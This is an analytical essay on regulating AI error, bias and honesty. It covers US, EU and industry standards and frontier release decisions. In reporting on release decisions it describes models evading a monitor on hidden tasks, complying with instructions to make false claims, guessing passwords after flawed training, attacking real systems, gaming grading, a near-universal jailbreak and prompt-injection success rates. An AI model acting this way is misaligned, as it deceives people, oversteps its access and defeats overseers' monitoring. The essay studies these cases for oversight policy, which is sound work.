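In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for the federal government's own use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies were required to test such a system before using it, under conditions that reflect the expected real-world results, and to complete an impact assessment. They also had to monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.

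Agencies had a year to comply and were supposed to stop using systems that didn't meet the requirements. If an agency couldn't inspect a supplier's model, it could test the model by giving it inputs and studying the outputs. This is a sensible answer to the missing information in the hiring study. However, the memorandum set no maximum failure rate, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement, so the officials who judged the evidence worked for the agency that wanted to use the system. The rules also didn't cover state agencies, which run many US benefit programmes.

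The impact assessment must consider civil rights, and social bias falls under that requirement. A separate executive order from July 2025, on language models that agencies buy, addresses false information. It calls for models that answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. It also calls for "ideological neutrality", which concerns political slant rather than equal error rates between groups, so a model could be politically neutral and still misread one group's medical forms more often than another's.

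New York City has a narrower rule, Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates, or the rates at which people score above the median, by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

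The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so it lets them keep using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published ratio could help someone bring a case. The audit doesn't cover whether the tool picks good candidates, invents facts about their careers or misreports how it scored them.

Enforcement has also been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that city officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The law also applies only to tools that carry substantial weight in the decision, so an employer can avoid the audit it requires by concluding that its recruiters decide independently. This test is risky because people readily adopt a system's judgements.

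### Medical devices and a real pass mark

In the US, the FDA reviews evidence about many AI medical devices before hospitals can buy them. A company can usually meet the FDA's requirements by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through a separate review, and the riskiest devices need full approval.

The FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR shows how a numerical standard can work. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and can recommend a referral without a specialist reading the image. Its developer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The targets, set before the trial, were to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly give a negative result to at least 82.5% of the others. IDx-DR achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

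These targets suited one disease, one kind of patient and one decision. The system met the 85% target for detection rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could have been below the target. A standard should specify how certain the result must be as well as the minimum score.

Under an equivalence standard, a new device that performs as well as an older one may pass even if both miss more disease than a good specialist would. Small losses can also accumulate if each device is compared with the one before it, as with any rule of "no worse than now". The advantage is speed, because the company may not need to run a large trial.

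The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This avoids the EU rule's incentive to leave an old design unchanged, but it relies on predicting which changes will matter.

Medical device reviewers treat false information mainly as diagnostic error, and they can compare results by sex, age or ethnicity for signs of bias. They have no general test for whether a model conceals what it did. The lack of a test matters little for software that labels a photograph, but it matters more for a language model that reports which records it searched. US law excludes some software from device review if it gives clinicians recommendations and lets them check the basis for themselves. If the software gave a confident but false account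 of that basis, it would undermine the reason for the exclusion.

### Why certifying an organisation doesn't certify a system

Under NIST's voluntary framework, organisations govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI, but decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. A 2024 companion document on AI that generates text and images lists harmful bias and "confabulation", its word for hallucination, among the risks to manage. An organisation could follow both documents carefully and still accept a 5% rate of wrongful refusals.

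ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should set policies for AI, assign responsibility, assess risks and keep improving. Private certifiers check organisations against it. Autischer and colleagues point out that it isn't a technical specification for individual systems, so a certificate doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act.

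Suppose the claims assistant's supplier has a certificate. An auditor may have found that the supplier has a procedure for testing bias, that trained people carry it out, and that managers review the results. The assistant could still wrongly refuse 4% of group B's claims, and the supplier might have measured, recorded and accepted that figure. The certificate could also cover a department that had nothing to do with the assistant, so a buyer should check its scope before relying on it.

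ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, omits some of the management processes that EU law requires. BSI (2026), the British standards body, finds that it does not cover reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or a strategy for legal compliance. Some of its controls are also optional. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in 2024 the EU's AI Office judged it not fully aligned with the AI Act. EN 18286 fills those gaps, but it is also a quality management standard and gives no more guidance than ISO/IEC 42001 on how often a system may fail.

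Good management still helps, because a supplier that records every version of its model and investigates complaints is more likely to notice a fault and fix it. The agency could reasonably ask for a certificate when it chooses a supplier, then ask separately for the assistant's error rates on files like the agency's own.

### Flexible standards or numbers

The best argument for flexible standards is that an error rate that is excellent for one task can be unacceptable for another. A legislature can't list every task, and a threshold that was strict in 2024 may be far too lenient for 2026 systems. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* therefore proposes tests for what counts as appropriate protection, with controls on data, oversight and accuracy that become stricter as the risk grows.

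Numerical thresholds can also distort behaviour, for example when developers treat the four-fifths rule as a target. A national limit on wrongful refusals could similarly lead an agency to approve almost everything.

But flexibility lets the provider decide what its own system has to achieve. If a regulator finds that the claims assistant wrongly refuses 4% of group B's claims, the provider can reply that this rate is appropriate, and the regulator has to argue from the beginning that it isn't. A large company can afford that argument better than most claimants can. Vague duties don't necessarily help small companies, which can't tell how much testing is enough. The EU postponed its rules partly because providers lacked guidance on this.

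The law could require each provider to publish, before testing, what it counts as a failure, the highest failure rate it will accept in each group, and how many cases it will test. The number of cases matters because a low failure rate in a small test is weak evidence. The AI Act already requires thresholds to be defined in advance, so requiring their publication would be a modest addition. Buyers could then compare products, and a regulator could reject a limit that was too high, without the law having to set one limit for every use.

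For common tasks with serious consequences, such as deciding benefit claims, a regulator could go further and set the maximum error rate itself. It could start from the error rates of existing caseworkers and revise the limit as systems improve. IDx-DR's trial shows that experts can agree on numbers when the task is specific enough. Statistical certificates like those Levy and Perl propose would also need such a limit.

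## How developers of the most capable models decide on release

Many companies that sell AI systems for hiring, lending or benefits build them on a general-purpose model from another developer. That developer decides on release before it knows most of what people will use the model for. Its formal decision therefore centres on the narrower question of whether the model could help cause a catastrophe.

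Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for deciding on release, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### Which results count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. The first is helping people with basic scientific training to make known chemical and biological weapons, and the second is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third is committing sabotage inside an organisation that relies heavily on AI. The fourth is replacing Anthropic's entire research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress. A separate framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with the law, also covers cyberattacks.

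The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, OpenAI has since added a governance framework that describes this work in more legal terms.

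The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also covers models that might undermine human control. The company first runs early-warning tests, then decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
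| Dangerous capabilities | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Deceptive behaviour | Threshold for the ability to commit sabotage, none for how often a model misleads people | Research topic without a threshold | Levels for the ability to undermine control, none for how often a model misleads people |
| False information | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Social bias | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

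Most of these thresholds describe abilities in words, such as giving "significant" help to someone making a weapon. Test scores inform the decision, but a person still has to judge whether they show that the model's help would be significant.

The harms also have to be enormous. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A benefits system could wrongly refuse 2,000 people a year and still fall far below that threshold.

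This focus is reasonable because a hospital or benefits agency can't do much to stop strangers using the same model to make a weapon, so the developer has to deal with that risk. The agency can measure errors on its own files far better than the developer can, but this division of work protects claimants only if the agency does measure them.

### Who decides, and when they would delay

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If the case for release depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

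Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of senior staff recommends whether to release a model, leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body reviews the safety case for a model that has reached a critical capability level. No outsider has a vote at any of the three companies.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its rivals and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic (2026) adds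 in the policy's changelog that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

The argument about rivals is partly persuasive, but it makes the standard depend on what other companies do. A model that was too risky to release in March could become acceptable in June because a competitor had released a riskier one. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

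Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and, every three to six months, a redacted Risk Report on all its models. As Anthropic explains, the California law SB 53 has required some of these disclosures from developers of the most powerful models since January 2026.

### The release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

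In the tests for weapons, Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On another virology test, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons and kept the safeguards this requires, including filters that block dangerous requests.

For new weapons, Anthropic relied more on expert opinion. Biologists who worked with the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, and no expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was below the threshold for new weapons, but still restricted a wider range of biology requests as a precaution.

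Anthropic was less cautious about manipulation. A version of the model trained without the usual refusals scored within the range for the higher risk tier on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Those criticisms are fair, but when Anthropic was uncertain about known weapons, it assumed that the model had the ability, and it could have done the same here.

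Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold for AI research also depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic's main evidence was that its staff had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing senior researchers. In February, after testing an earlier model, the company admitted that ruling out the threshold it then used required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

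In cybersecurity, Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two risk tiers but said it was getting closer to the higher one. Because of the worrying results, Anthropic restricted who could use certain abilities, but it still put the model on sale. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as a possible cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

The US government had interrupted the release of the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more abruptly. Anthropic suspended access to them on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access.

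### How lower honesty entered the decision

The system card also covers alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic began with its August 2026 Risk Report, which argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against those intentions. Anthropic then asked which parts of that argument were different for the new model.

Part of the argument is that the models aren't very good at acting in secret. In the LinuxArena test, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its written reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings.

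Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at evading its oversight, partly because the company now uses a stronger monitor. But the 22% success rate was measured against that monitor. Anthropic also doesn't say what success rate would have changed its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to that threshold.

Another part of the argument is that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. Anthropic left this part unchanged because it found nothing in Mythos 5.1's behaviour that implied more risk than Mythos 5 had posed. That judgement included the model's lower honesty under pressure. On MASK, which compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure, Mythos 5.1 stuck to its own belief in 85% of cases, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Opus 5.

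The drop came from instructions to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but complied on the grounds that the request was "low-harm".

Other measures of honesty improved. The model was less likely than its predecessors to misrepresent a file's contents or claim to have finished a task when it hadn't. These results are more relevant to a benefits agency than the moon landing example, because a claims assistant with similar failings could report a check it never made.

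Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for the question it asked, since a model that will write a hoax about the moon landing on request isn't much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The choice of Mythos 5 as the comparison is harder to defend, because being no riskier than that model is a weak recommendation. Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a security exercise, and incidents of this kind had led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by alignment failures from "very low" to "low". Compared with Opus 5, the new model was less honest under pressure and behaved slightly worse overall.

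Anthropic also released Fable 5.1 with a fault it had already found. Some training exercises had shown the model a login screen without giving it a password, and had rewarded it for guessing one. In a later test with different exercises, the model tried to guess the login details every time. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future training, but that doesn't change Fable 5.1. Every other Claude model in the test did the same, so an agency couldn't avoid the problem by choosing one of those. The agency should make sure the claims assistant can't try passwords on the hospital portal.

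The tests for false information and social bias have no pass mark. On a test of factual knowledge without internet access, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On a standard test of social stereotypes, it recognised every question that didn't contain enough information to answer. It answered 89.9% of the other questions correctly, and its errors leaned only slightly away from stereotypes. That is a good result, but the test can't show whether the model misreads medical forms from clinics that serve a particular group.

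Google's October 2026 account of Gemini 4 Argon has a similar emphasis. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The sabotage result is reassuring about a loss of control, but it is little evidence of how often Argon would claim to have searched medical records when it had not, a much less dramatic but probably more common failure.

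### From a released model to an approved use

An agency can't treat a release as approval for its own task, even if the developer tested something similar, because the agency's instructions and settings can change the result. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of conversations through the developer interface with no added instructions, and in 94% in Anthropic's own app, which adds a set of standing instructions. A company that built a counselling service on the developer interface and relied on the 94% figure could greatly overestimate how often its service would respond appropriately.

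The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic encourages companies that build on the model to add comparable safeguards.

Instructions can also do harm. Mythos 5.1's lower honesty appeared mainly when its instructions asked for false statements, and the deployer usually writes the instructions in a finished product. An agency is unlikely to tell its claims assistant to lie, but it might tell it to "sound confident in every refusal letter", and should test whether that instruction leads the assistant to hide doubts.

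A different model may even answer the request. In one test of whether instructions hidden in files could hijack the model, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 because safety filters had flagged them. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded, but about 10% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 did. The test consisted of coding tasks full of attacks, so ordinary benefit claims would trigger the filters much less often. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, which used similar filters, it said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. But a biology filter might flag some medical files, so the agency should record which model handled each claim and measure each model's errors separately.

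The agency often can't inspect the model or its training data, so it needs some information from the developer. The most useful items are the exact model version, advance notice of changes, when the filters hand over to another model, whether training ever penalised the model's written reasoning, and the known weaknesses, with the number of tests behind each figure.

The agency can supply the knowledge of the task that the developer lacks. It can describe how caseworkers use the recommendations, create realistic test files with invented claimants, and report failures along with the number of claims the assistant handled.

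Sharing real files is harder because Anthropic keeps all data sent to Fable 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days to detect misuse, though it says it won't train models on the data. An agency that handles medical certificates would have to check whether privacy law allows even this limited retention.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 shows developers how to comply with them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

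Developers that sign the transparency chapter agree to document how they built the model, what it can do and how others can integrate it. A company that builds a system on the model can ask for the information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the developer should normally reply within 14 days. This would help the supplier of a claims assistant, but the chapter doesn't require the developer to test the model on benefit claims. The agency that buys the assistant also has to rely on its supplier to pass the information on.

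The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. It covers four main risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether a model poses other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could in principle count as one.

For each main risk, the developer defines tiers, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must normally send a report to the EU's AI Office before release. It should also let independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

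The Code asks for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes as one that "goes beyond best practice". The wording is demanding, but the developer still sets the tiers and is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office doesn't approve each model in advance, but it can challenge a poor judgement, which gives it more influence than a reader of a system card has.

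### Doubts among the developers' own staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies doubt whether their strongest internal models can ever be released safely. According to the report, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies.

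OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow down its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold a model back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe.

Anthropic raises a serious concern about models used only inside a company. A model that helps write the company's code and train its successors has the access it would need for sabotage, even if the public never uses it. Keeping the model internal prevents misuse by outsiders but does not reduce the risk of sabotage.

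The report is hard to weigh because "many employees" isn't a measured share and outsiders can't examine the models. But the employees' doubts are more credible because they know more about the models than anyone else and some may have a financial interest in releasing them. As one possible check, Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models it has already analysed publicly. This check depends on Anthropic reaching that conclusion.

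### Proposals for outside judgement

Outsiders test some models before release, but they only advise the developer and can't block the release. METR had ten business days to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and also used information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate large AI research projects. METR said its work was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

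The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 for a short initial period and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway, arguing that nobody can completely prevent such jailbreaks and that the aim is to make them slow and costly.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge it. Mythos 5.1 didn't cross that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they may receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so the company can make its decision before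 they give their verdict.

Anthropic asked another of its own models, Mythos 5, to review the whole alignment assessment. The review described the draft as accurate but noted that it left out some incidents. Anthropic explained that two of them involved outside partners whose permission it needed. This kind of review may catch mistakes, but it can't replace a reviewer that Anthropic didn't build.

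Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their models, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt small companies, but could also miss one with a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as training such models takes less computing power.

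Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also made proposals in a July 2026 essay, and an industry standards body was under discussion in September. The FRONTIER bill and an unpublished White House framework for evaluating models would involve the government.

Who controls the testing matters as much as what it covers. An industry-run body would have the expertise and could probably get access to unreleased models quickly. But if developers paid for it and chose its standards, it would have a reason to set limits their models already meet. A government body would be more independent of the companies and could have the power to block a release, but it might be slow, lack specialists, or use that power for political ends. Either body would need to publish its limits before testing and allow appeals against its decisions.

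A body that tests only for catastrophic risk would not help the benefits agency decide whether its system is ready to deploy. Anthropic's June proposal defines catastrophic risk in line with California's law, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Thousands of separate wrongful refusals of benefits would not meet that definition.

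An outside body could also test for ordinary failures that matter to many deployers, such as how often a model with a daily target reports checks it didn't make. It could run that test once for each new version and publish the rate. Each agency would then only have to find out how its own instructions, files and caseworkers change the result.
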